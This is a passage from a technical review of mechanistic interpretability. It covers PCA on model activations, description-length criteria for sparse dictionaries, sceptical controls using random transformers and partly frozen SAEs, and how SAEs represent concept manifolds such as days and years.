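PCA can also fail when the concepts are orthogonal, because its axes are arbitrary among directions of equal variance. Exactly equal variances are rare in real data, but nearly equal ones cause much the same problem.

### Choosing what varies

The leading principal components of a model's activations on ordinary text reflect whatever varies most in that text. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) applied PCA to GPT-2 small's activations on about 51 million tokens of web text. Several prominent directions tracked a token's position in the sequence, but a random selection of other directions was not particularly interpretable.

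PCA tends to give more readable results when researchers first choose a set of activations that differ in one respect. Suppose a model answers many questions while playing many roles, and the activation for role $r$ on question $q$ is

$$h_{rq} = m + p_r + t_q + e_{rq},$$

where $m$ is a constant, $p_r$ is the effect of the role, $t_q$ is the effect of the question and $e_{rq}$ is everything else. If we average over the questions for each role, $t_q$ contributes the same amount to every average, because all the roles answer the same questions. Subtracting the overall mean removes it. The leftover term also shrinks, since averaging $n$ independent errors divides their variance by $n$. What remains is mostly the variation in $p_r$, so PCA finds the main ways in which the roles differ.

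Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this idea to the characters that chat models can play. They chose 275 roles, such as editor and egregore, and collected 1,200 responses per role from each of three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). After discarding responses that didn't express the role, they averaged the activations for each role, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Between 4 and 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variance among these vectors.

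PC1 was easy to interpret. Characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models' default assistant character was very close to the evaluator end. The correlation between the roles' positions on PC1 was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components were less clear. PC2 seemed to run from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their labels for PC3.

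The readable axis, PC1, may not be the same axis in another model, so Lu and colleagues recommend computing the assistant direction as a difference between two averages. When they projected activations from ordinary chat responses onto the persona components, the components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. An axis can therefore account for much of the variance in a chosen set of activations but only a modest share of the variance in the model's activations generally.

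Emotions are a second example. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats, on Gemma 2 27B, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. Hollowell used 205,200 short stories, each written to depict one of 171 emotions, with the same 100 topics for every emotion. He averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the overall mean. He then ran PCA on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed from the emotion vectors the leading components that explained half of the neutral variance. This procedure treats the highest-variance directions of ordinary text as a nuisance to remove before the main PCA.

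PC1 of the cleaned vectors carried 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), compared with 0.81 for Claude. PC2 correlated at 0.67 with arousal (how activating an emotion is), but only with the full set of emotions and only in late layers, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. PC2 and PC3 carried similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%, and arousal was spread across both.

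The effect of a near tie is easy to calculate. If two components have variances $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, and a new sample of stories adds a small covariance $\varepsilon$ between them, the principal axes rotate by an angle $\varphi$ with

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_2 - \lambda_3}.$$

PC2 and PC3 differ by 1.8 percentage points of variance, so a covariance of only 0.9 points between them rotates the axes by 22.5 degrees. PC1 and PC2 differ by 13.3 points, so the same covariance rotates them by less than 4 degrees. This would explain why the valence axis is stable and the arousal axis isn't.

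Other studies found a similar pattern. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), PC1 alone recovered valence scores with a correlation of up to 0.89, while no single component did better than 0.54 for arousal. The scores were the model's own ratings of the emotion words, not human ratings. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports peak correlations between PC1 and human valence ratings of 0.72 to 0.83 in two smaller open models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median of 0.90 (range 0.47 to 0.98) for models that process images as well as text. That study used only six emotions, so each correlation rests on six points. Its finding that two components always explained more than half of the variance is also less informative than it seems, because six vectors have at most five components once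 the mean is removed, so the top two must explain at least 40%.

The evidence that PC1 tracks valence is fairly strong, given how many models it covers. However, the result depends largely on the researchers' decision to vary emotion and hold the topics fixed. PCA then found the largest difference within that set. It can't find a concept that nobody thought to vary, which is what researchers hope to do with sparse dictionaries.

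### Weighting directions by what they affect

PCA also ignores how a direction affects later layers. Suppose one direction has variance 9 but no influence on later layers, and another has variance 1 and determines the output. PCA ranks the first direction higher because it has 90% of the variance. Bushnaq and colleagues designed the local interaction basis to correct this. They kept the assumption that a layer has no more concepts than dimensions, to test the simplest version of the theory.

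The method starts with PCA, drops directions with almost no variance, and rescales the rest so that each has variance 1. It then computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how much each component in the next layer changes with each direction in this one. It stacks these matrices over many inputs and takes their singular vectors, which give new orthogonal axes ordered by their effect on the next layer. It discards axes with almost no effect and scales the others by the size of their effect. The method works backwards from the last layer, so it always measures a direction's effect on components it has already found relevant.

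This helped in some respects on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add numbers modulo 113, a task with a known algorithm. In the middle layer, the PCA bases contained about 14 components that seemed irrelevant to the output, while the new bases contained 3. But the new components were not consistently purer. In a small image classifier, the new basis put the distinction between animals and vehicles into a single direction in each layer, while PCA spread it over several. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct category raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that this interpretation was correct.

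The method did not improve interpretability on GPT-2 small. The first four directions tracked position, as some principal components did, and most of the other directions inspected had no clear meaning. For one direction, most of the strongest examples were the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain the examples with intermediate values. The interactions between layers were only slightly sparser than with PCA, and the difference was noisy.

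Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the assumption about the number of concepts was wrong for language models. Under the forum post announcing *The Local Interaction Basis*, a reader asked whether the derivatives might have missed connections that were temporarily insensitive to small changes. The reply was that measuring gradients along a whole path gave similar results, and that language models probably do have sparse representations with more directions than dimensions. One negative result on a small model can't establish that, but it does suggest that ranking directions by variance isn't PCA's only problem with language models, since ranking them by effect did no better.

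### Counting bits

If a basis may have more directions than dimensions, some rule has to limit its size. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) take their rule from the minimum description length principle, that the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to state. Suppose we want to send activation vectors to someone who must rebuild them to within a fixed error. We send the dictionary once, then a list of active latents and their values for each vector. With enough vectors, the dictionary adds a negligible number of bits per vector, and nearly all the bits go to the lists.

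Picking out one latent from a dictionary of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits. If its value takes another $B$ bits, the description length of a vector is at most about

$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

With 8-bit values, a code with 4 active latents out of 1,024 takes $4 \times (10 + 8) = 72$ bits. A code with 3 active latents out of 1,048,576 takes $3 \times (20 + 8) = 84$ bits. The second code is sparser but longer because identifying each active latent takes 20 bits instead of 10. Using three active latents instead of four would save bits only if the larger dictionary had fewer than 65,536 entries.

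Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a public SAE for GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. With 7-bit values, the SAE's code takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 original coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, so that L0 is always 1. They give its code length as 13,993 bits, but this seems to be a slip, because they multiply the value bits by $\log_2 D$ where the formula adds the two. The sum is about 2,006 bits, so the SAE still has the shortest code of the three.

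As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are lossless. PCA would be a stronger baseline. At 7 bits per coefficient, 1,405 bits can encode about 200 principal components, so the SAE's description is shorter at equal accuracy only if those 200 components explain less than 93% of the variance.

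*Interpretability as Compression* compares SAEs of different sizes, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, that have the same reconstruction error on test images. The paper's forum version explains that the description length was calculated after reducing the precision of the latents' values as far as the error limit allowed. Very large, very sparse dictionaries had long codes, and their latents looked like whole memorised digits. Small dictionaries with many active latents also had long codes, and their latents looked like tiny fragments or principal components. A dictionary between these extremes had the shortest code, and its latents were longer line segments, like pen strokes, that several digits could share.

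The result is attractive because choosing by bit count gave the dictionary that a person would probably choose. But the data were images of digits rather than a language model's activations, and the researchers judged the latents by looking at them.

Description length also gives a reason to avoid some feature splitting. If a yes-or-no fact is true with probability $p$, sending it takes an average of

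$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Suppose two concepts each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or it could add a third latent for inputs that contain both. The third latent always lowers L0. If the concepts are independent, however, it raises the description length slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, it lowers the length to 0.69 bits, so a combined latent pays for itself only when the combination is common.

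If each latent is coded separately, the same calculation gives the faulty dictionary produced by absorption a shorter description than the correct one. In Chanin and colleagues' toy example, where concept 1 occurred only with concept 0, the correct dictionary needs $H(0.25) + H(0.05) = 1.10$ bits for the two concepts. Absorption cuts latent 0's activity from 25% to 20% of inputs, which reduces the total to $H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 1.01$ bits.

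Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, where a specific latent can be active only if a more general one is. The sender first states whether "animal" applies and, if it does, then states whether "bird" applies. For the toy example this takes $H(0.25) + 0.25 \times H(0.20) = 0.99$ bits, slightly fewer than the absorbed version, and the general latent stays active wherever its concept is present. Whether description length favors absorption therefore depends on which codes we allow.

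### Why the shortest code isn't enough

A zip file is shorter than the text it encodes and much harder to read. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity. If $z$ is made up of the activities $z_i$ of separate latents, and $e$ is the explanation of an activity pattern, they require

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

A person who understands each latent separately should also understand any combination of them. In the phrase "big blue bouncy ball", for example, each word adds its own piece of meaning. Otherwise, understanding one latent could mean checking it against all the others, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has over 300 million pairs. A nonlinear decoder might give a shorter code, but the effect of one latent would then depend on which others were active.

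SAEs and PCA both decode linearly, so each latent or component adds a fixed direction in proportion to its activity. But even though the vectors add independently, their explanations in words may not add up. For example, the latent for words starting with S can be inactive on such a word because another latent has absorbed that word. The additivity condition therefore describes what people want from a dictionary better than what linear decoders provide.

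Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, give a more general reason to doubt that a compact code will be easy to interpret. They treat a layer as a communication channel with limited capacity. If most concepts are absent most of the time, reserving a neuron for each one wastes capacity, so we should expect an efficient network to have polysemantic neurons. They calculate that when each concept is absent with probability $S$, an optimal code needs about $1 - S$ dimensions per concept, so concepts absent 90% of the time could fit ten to a dimension. This roughly matches the behaviour of Elhage and colleagues' toy models.

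They conjecture that the closer a code comes to the optimum, the harder it is to interpret. In support, they describe a task whose optimal code no efficient algorithm could decode, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. This constructed example shows that a short code can be completely opaque, though not that language models learn such codes. Ayonrinde and colleagues' position still holds because they look for the shortest code that is also additive, but it depends heavily on additivity.

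Marshall and Kirchner also offer an explanation for networks' high energy compaction that doesn't involve concepts. Networks are often trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at every step. If a code has no redundancy and each of five layers loses 20% of its neurons, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the information gets through. An error-correcting code could carry 80% of a layer's original capacity through all five. Redundancy makes neurons correlated, which concentrates variance in fewer principal components.

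They measured this by fitting a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{\alpha}$, to the variances. With 1,000 components, the first ten carry 39% of the variance if $\alpha$ is −1 and 94% if it is −2. In image autoencoders, more dropout generally produced a steeper decline. So training a layer to be robust to noise can make it more compact in PCA's sense without necessarily making its leading components more meaningful.

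In their last experiment, Marshall and Kirchner gave automated interpretability scores to random directions in GPT-2 XL, which were chosen without any compactness criterion. The random directions scored well in layers where single neurons scored badly, and vice versa. The neuron scores came from earlier work that used a stronger model for the predictions, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable. Marshall and Kirchner concluded that the two kinds of description might complement each other.

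## The sceptical case: interpretable components can come from the data and the scoring

Sceptics have a general explanation for why even random directions, like those Marshall and Kirchner tested, can score well. Text consists of parts that people can name, such as words, topics and languages, and any one passage contains only a few of them. Almost any transformation that keeps different texts distinguishable will preserve some of this structure. A sparse dictionary learned from the transformed text can then contain components that people recognise, whether or not the network uses them.

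Olshausen and Field's dictionary of edges already hinted at this, since it involved no trained network.

### A network that prices parcels

A latent can look right without being one of the network's own variables. Suppose a network calculates postage. One layer holds a parcel's weight $w$ and volume $v$, and later layers compute the postage as $w + 3v$. All the data come from a shop that sells books, pillows and lamps, whose $(w, v)$ values are (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3) respectively.

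A dictionary with one latent for weight and one for volume needs both latents for every parcel. A dictionary with latents along (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3) needs only one per parcel, so it scores better on sparsity. Its latents can also be described perfectly as books, pillows and lamps. Even an intervention would seem to confirm these descriptions, because adding (1, 4) to an activation vector raises the price by 13, the cost of posting a pillow.

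However, no later layer treats pillows as a unit. This only becomes visible with an item the shop doesn't sell, such as a dumbbell with weight 6 and almost no volume. It costs 6 to post, and the network predicts this correctly. If only one latent may be active, the product dictionary describes the dumbbell as about 1.4 books, which would cost 9.9 to post. The dictionary's latents reflect the products the shop sells rather than the weight and volume the network uses.

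### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for interpretable latents in networks with random weights. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It covers Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

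- The ordinary trained model.
- The same model before any training ("step 0").
- A re-randomised model, where Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaces each trained weight matrix.
- A re-randomised model that keeps the trained word embeddings.
- A control that keeps all the trained weights but gives each token a fresh random vector every time it occurs, so that the word "papers" never enters the model the same way twice.

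They scored 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent from examples of its activity. It then received texts with some tokens marked and predicted from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

Trained and random models had similar scores, both far above the control's. Four sample latents from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57, which is about chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often far lower for the control. The pattern held for dictionaries of different sizes and, in some of the models, with ten times as much training data.

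The control is useful because it has learned weights but doesn't receive consistent words, whereas the random models receive real text but have learned nothing. The models that received consistent words had the high scores, as the sceptics' argument predicts. But a trained model can't use much of what it has learned when its input is noise, so the control doesn't show that learning adds nothing.

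The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the dictionary. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones but had similar interpretability scores.

### How random weights can preserve sparsity

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The simpler one is that the input is already sparse and random layers leave it that way. If an input is $x = Dz$, with few nonzero entries in $z$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

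$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The coefficients $z$ are the same, and only the directions have changed. For example, stretching the plane horizontally by a factor of two turns the earlier example's three vectors, which were 120 degrees apart, into (2, 0), (−1, 0.87) and (−1, −0.87). A dictionary of three entries still reconstructs every input with an L0 of 1.

The other explanation is that random networks create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed sparse artificial data, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, through a small random two-layer network, then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs. To reach a given explained variance on the inputs, SAEs needed far fewer active latents for the sparse data than for the noise. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, because they were fairly sparse even when the input was noise. Word vectors showed a similar effect. If this happens in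 transformers too, some of the sparsity that SAEs rely on needs neither learning nor structured data. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

### Latents for single words

The two kinds of model did differ in how simple their latents were. Heap and colleagues measured how a latent's activity was spread over the vocabulary. If a share $p_t$ of the activity falls on token $t$, the entropy is

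$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

The entropy is 0 for a latent that is active on only one token and 3 for one that is equally active on eight. In trained models, it rose from layer to layer, which makes sense if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise.

One latent in a step-0 model was active on the word "papers". Another, in layer 20 of a re-randomised model, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such latents are to be expected, because each token enters the model as the same vector every time and random layers don't completely erase it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for that token. The description "the word 'papers'" then predicts the first latent's activity almost perfectly.

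This supports a common reply to the experiment, that the similarity comes partly from the scoring. A latent for the word "papers" contributes at least as much to an average score as one for a complicated idea. Suppose every latent in a random model tracks a single word and scores 0.9, while in a trained model half the latents do the same and the other half track abstract concepts and score 0.8. The trained model then has the lower average, 0.85, although it is the only one with abstract latents.

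Results for individual latents in the largest Pythia model fit this account. In the random versions, latents that were active on a wider range of tokens tended to score worse. The trained model also had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar difference in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a randomly weighted copy of their one-layer transformer. Many of the SAE's latents were active on single tokens. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

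The reply defends SAEs but concedes that average automated scores can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs capture anything extra from trained transformers. They don't claim that SAEs capture nothing extra, and they tested only one family of models.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

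Another control is to keep the trained network and make part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 latents. The three controls restrict either the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, or the encoder, which sets their activity:

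- Frozen Decoder gives the latents random directions that never change. The encoder trains normally.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets the directions move, but pulls them back if their cosine with the starting direction falls below 0.8. The encoder again trains normally.
- Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder's random directions, so chance largely determines which inputs activate a latent. The activation thresholds and the decoder still train.

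If the usual metrics detect learned concepts, the fully trained SAE should beat all three easily.

The researchers used four metrics, including explained variance. To measure automated interpretability, they gave GPT-4o-mini a description of a latent and scored how accurately it picked out the texts that activate the latent. Half of the test texts activated the latent, so chance accuracy is 0.5. For probing, they selected the latent that best separated texts with different labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it predicted the label.

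The editing test swaps latent values between subjects such as Paris and Tokyo. A good edit makes the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts unchanged.

The table gives averages over three training runs with BatchTopK and an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
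|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Soft-Frozen latents averaged 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. With JumpReLU, explained variance was 0.58 for Frozen Decoder, about 0.60 for Frozen Encoder, and 0.85 after full training. The paper also tests whether SAEs recover known directions in synthetic data.

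### What the controls match, and what they don't

No single control tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches the trained SAE on every metric. They say in their abstract that the controls match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but the 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder control and the 0.73 from the Soft-Frozen Decoder control.

The researchers also tested 30 comparisons per metric for statistical significance, across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each version had only three runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

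The probing result undermines the usual metrics the most. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a label by chance. Even keeping the directions completely fixed lowered accuracy by only three percentage points. The gap was somewhat wider when a classifier could use five latents, at 0.849 for the trained SAE and 0.797 for the best control.

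The editing score needs a different baseline. An edit that changes nothing fails on the target fact but leaves all the others alone, so it should score about 0.5. In layer 12, Frozen Decoder has only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over this baseline, while Frozen Encoder has almost two thirds. In layer 19 and in Llama 3 8B, the controls nearly match the trained SAEs, but this shows very little because the trained SAEs themselves scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One Frozen Decoder run on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero, and still scored 0.485.

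The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active. Both decoder controls let the encoder learn this, so it isn't very surprising that their latents have good descriptions. Frozen Encoder is the more relevant control because it makes the pattern of activity largely random. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Some of these had recognisable meanings, so random directions can produce interpretable latents, but far fewer than training does.

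### How random is "near random"?

Soft-Frozen Decoder is the control that comes closest to full training, and the case against the metrics depends heavily on describing its directions as nearly random. Some simple arithmetic, which is not in the paper, suggests that they can contain a lot of learned information. Let $u$ be a latent's starting direction. A direction at the limit can be written as

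$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,r,$$

where $r$ has length one and is perpendicular to $u$. The squares 0.64 and 0.36 add up to one. Training can choose $r$ freely, so up to 0.6 of the direction's length can be learned.

A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02, with any given target. If training aligns $r$ with the target, the cosine rises to roughly $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.6$, or 0.62, which is about 30 times as large.

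Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that a given concept's direction lies within reach of any starting direction. This rules out a full match, but a latent can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any target. For the same reason, their observation that directions stay close to their starting points early in training is weaker evidence than it seems. After 10% of training, explained variance had reached 0.82 and the cosines with the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8, which still allows a learned component of 0.6.

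They also tested stricter limits. The next table shows those results alongside results for the version whose random directions were spread evenly and never moved. The second column gives the largest possible learned part, which is $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$ for a cosine limit of $\tau$.

| Cosine limit | Learned part, at most | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
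| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| None | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

A learned part of at most 0.31 closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between fully frozen and fully trained directions, and about three quarters of the gap in editing. Small changes to the directions evidently matter a lot for these two metrics. Probing scores do not improve in this way, so the criticism of probing as a metric still applies.

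The Frozen Decoder in the first table also used some information about the activations. Its directions were drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they tended to lie closer to the leading principal components. This raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in an early abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The current version presents the results as a criticism of evaluation methods and explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs. The experiments better support this narrower claim. The network was trained in every condition, so even a partly random SAE was applied to activations that could contain learned concepts. Its success therefore can't show that those concepts came from the data alone.

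### Why a trained model should resemble its data

A more basic objection to the data-structure argument is that a language model predicts text better if it learns the regularities in that text, so a good model should form many of the same concepts that people use to describe its data. A latent may match a category in the data because almost any transformation of the data preserves that category, because the network learned it, or both. Experiments with random networks show that the first explanation is possible, but they don't rule out the second for a trained network.

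The parcel example is also unusually favourable to the sceptics because its network has only one task. A language model deals with many unrelated subjects, and weight and volume matter in very few texts. Suppose one text in a thousand is about a parcel, and there are a thousand products. Replacing the two latents for weight and volume with a thousand product latents would lower L0 by only 0.001 on average, and would take 998 more latents, which could otherwise represent other subjects. A dictionary of limited size would probably do better to keep weight and volume. This advantage shrinks as dictionaries grow, since one with millions of latents has much more room for a list of products.

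## The case that concepts occupy subspaces and curves, not single directions

Weight and volume each had their own direction in the parcel example, but some concepts may have no single direction for a dictionary to find. Days of the week are the standard example. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, so the days fit on a circle rather than a straight line, and Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange them that way. A circle needs two dimensions, because days on opposite sides of it can have the same coordinate along either dimension alone. If many concepts are like this, single components from PCA or an SAE are the wrong unit to interpret.

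### Covering a ring

Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a ring, $h = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $\theta$ goes through 360 degrees in a year and all dates are equally likely. PCA finds the plane of the ring, and two components reconstruct every point exactly. But as with the three vectors 120 degrees apart, any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane would do this equally well.

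Suppose a sparse dictionary has $n$ directions spaced evenly around the ring, and only one may be active at a time. For a point at an angle $\delta$ from the nearest direction, the best coefficient is $\cos\delta$, which leaves a squared error of $1 - \cos^2\delta = \sin^2\delta$. The error is largest midway between two directions, where $\delta = 180°/n$.

| Directions | Largest $\delta$ | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
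|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 30° | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 15° | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Every point has energy 1, so four directions can lose half of a point's energy, while twelve never lose more than 7%.

These errors stay the same if we rotate all the directions together by any angle. Twelve latents might line up with the calendar months. After a rotation of 15 degrees, each would run from the middle of one month to the middle of the next, and a person would describe the latents differently although the network had not changed. The number of directions is just as arbitrary, since 24 would be more accurate than 12.

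Optimising for sparsity favours this kind of covering because the dictionary of twelve needs only one active component per date and loses only 2% on average, whereas exact reconstruction needs two for nearly every date.

The argument is weaker for weekdays than for dates. If the activations lie at only seven points on the ring, a dictionary with one direction per day reconstructs them perfectly with an L0 of 1, and no other choice of angles does as well. Its latents are sensible, but a reader couldn't tell from a list of them that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

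### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how real SAEs handle such shapes. A manifold, in their usage, is a smooth low-dimensional shape such as a curve or a curved surface. They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds $\mathcal{M}_i$:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

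where $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the familiar sum of scaled directions. They also separate the number of quantities that vary along a manifold from the number of dimensions it spans. A circle has one angle but spans two dimensions.

An SAE can then represent a manifold in three ways:

- Capture means that one fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error.
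- Shattering means that different latents cover different regions with little overlap, as in the ring example.
- Dilution means that overlapping sets of latents cover the regions, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

By this definition, an SAE captures a circle if two latents suffice. This is slightly too strict for ordinary SAEs, whose activations can't be negative. Two directions with nonnegative coefficients reach only the wedge between them, so a ring centred on zero needs at least three latents.

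Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when reconstruction is accurate, some $k$ dictionary directions span the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace, and no two directions in the dictionary overlap by a cosine of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. For a ring, where $k = 2$, that limit is 1/3. Neighbours among six directions spaced evenly around the ring have a cosine of 0.5, so the theorem doesn't apply once a dictionary has started to cover the ring piece by piece. The theorem also assumes an ideal procedure for finding the active latents, not an SAE's single encoding step.

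They then trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four present at a time. Capture was best when about four latents were active. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when many more were active, dilution occurred. Even the best setting can't have captured everything exactly, because four shapes together span about ten dimensions on average.

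Bhalla and colleagues studied real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled templates such as "They are {age} years old." with different values and ran PCA on the resulting activations. Days formed a circle, years a helix and colours a curved surface. The researchers chose what would vary, which is the same strategy that made emotions and personas readable. They also describe five of their nine concepts, including age and temperature, as lines or one-dimensional, although a line can bend through several dimensions.

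To test whether these shapes affect the model, they averaged the activations within bands of temperature, then moved one prompt's activation from each average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly. This is good evidence that position along the path affects the model's output, but weaker evidence that the path's curvature does, since moving along a straight temperature direction could also produce a smooth change.

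The main experiment covered SAEs of five designs with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. For each concept, the researchers added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Explained variance levelled off only after they had added many more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which they classify as dilution. For days of the week, individual latents responded most strongly to particular days. For years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit, so they activated every ten years. People can name the last digit of a year, so I don't think every piece of a diluted manifold is an arbitrary slice.

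Bhalla and colleagues also tried to group the latents that represent the same manifold. They recorded which latents were active on each input and fitted a model of how each pair interacts, controlling for the other latents. Latents that jointly span a manifold tend to be active together, while latents that cover separate regions of one tend to exclude each other, so both strong positive and strong negative links suggest a shared manifold. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as earlier work had done, did not separate the test concepts. The researchers still call their method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

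### An explanation for earlier failures

Bhalla and colleagues use this geometry to explain three known problems with SAEs. One is that separate training runs find different latents, as expected if many coverings of a manifold are equally good. They found some support for this when they compared SAEs of different designs. The directions matched poorly overall, but the SAEs represented each manifold in much the same way.

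Steering with a single latent is also often unreliable. On the ring, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) requires adding the second direction and removing the first. If we only add the second, we reach (1, 1), which is halfway to the target angle and 41% too far from the centre. The network may never have produced such an activation in training. If this explanation is right, single latents should steer better for concepts that lie along one direction. Testing this would be more informative than citing past failures.

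The third problem is poor automated descriptions, which they attribute to judging latents individually when only the group makes sense. This explanation fits dilution better than shattering, because a latent that covers March on the ring is easy to describe, and the description would predict its activity well.

### Choosing directions one after another

A less drastic response keeps single directions but changes how the encoder selects them. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm. The encoder starts with the whole activation vector as its remainder $r$ and repeats these steps:

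1. Compute the dot product of $r$ with every dictionary direction and choose the direction $v_j$ with the largest.
2. Add that dot product, $v_j \cdot r$, to the coefficient of component $j$.
3. Subtract $(v_j \cdot r)\,v_j$ from $r$.

Matching pursuit stops after a set number of steps. For example, if a dictionary has directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), their dot products with the activation vector (4, 1) are 4, 3.8 and 1. An encoder that kept the top two in a single pass would choose the first two, which point in similar directions. Matching pursuit first chooses (1, 0) and subtracts 4 times that direction, leaving (0, 1). The dot products with this remainder are 0, 0.6 and 1, so it chooses the third direction next and reconstructs the activation vector exactly.

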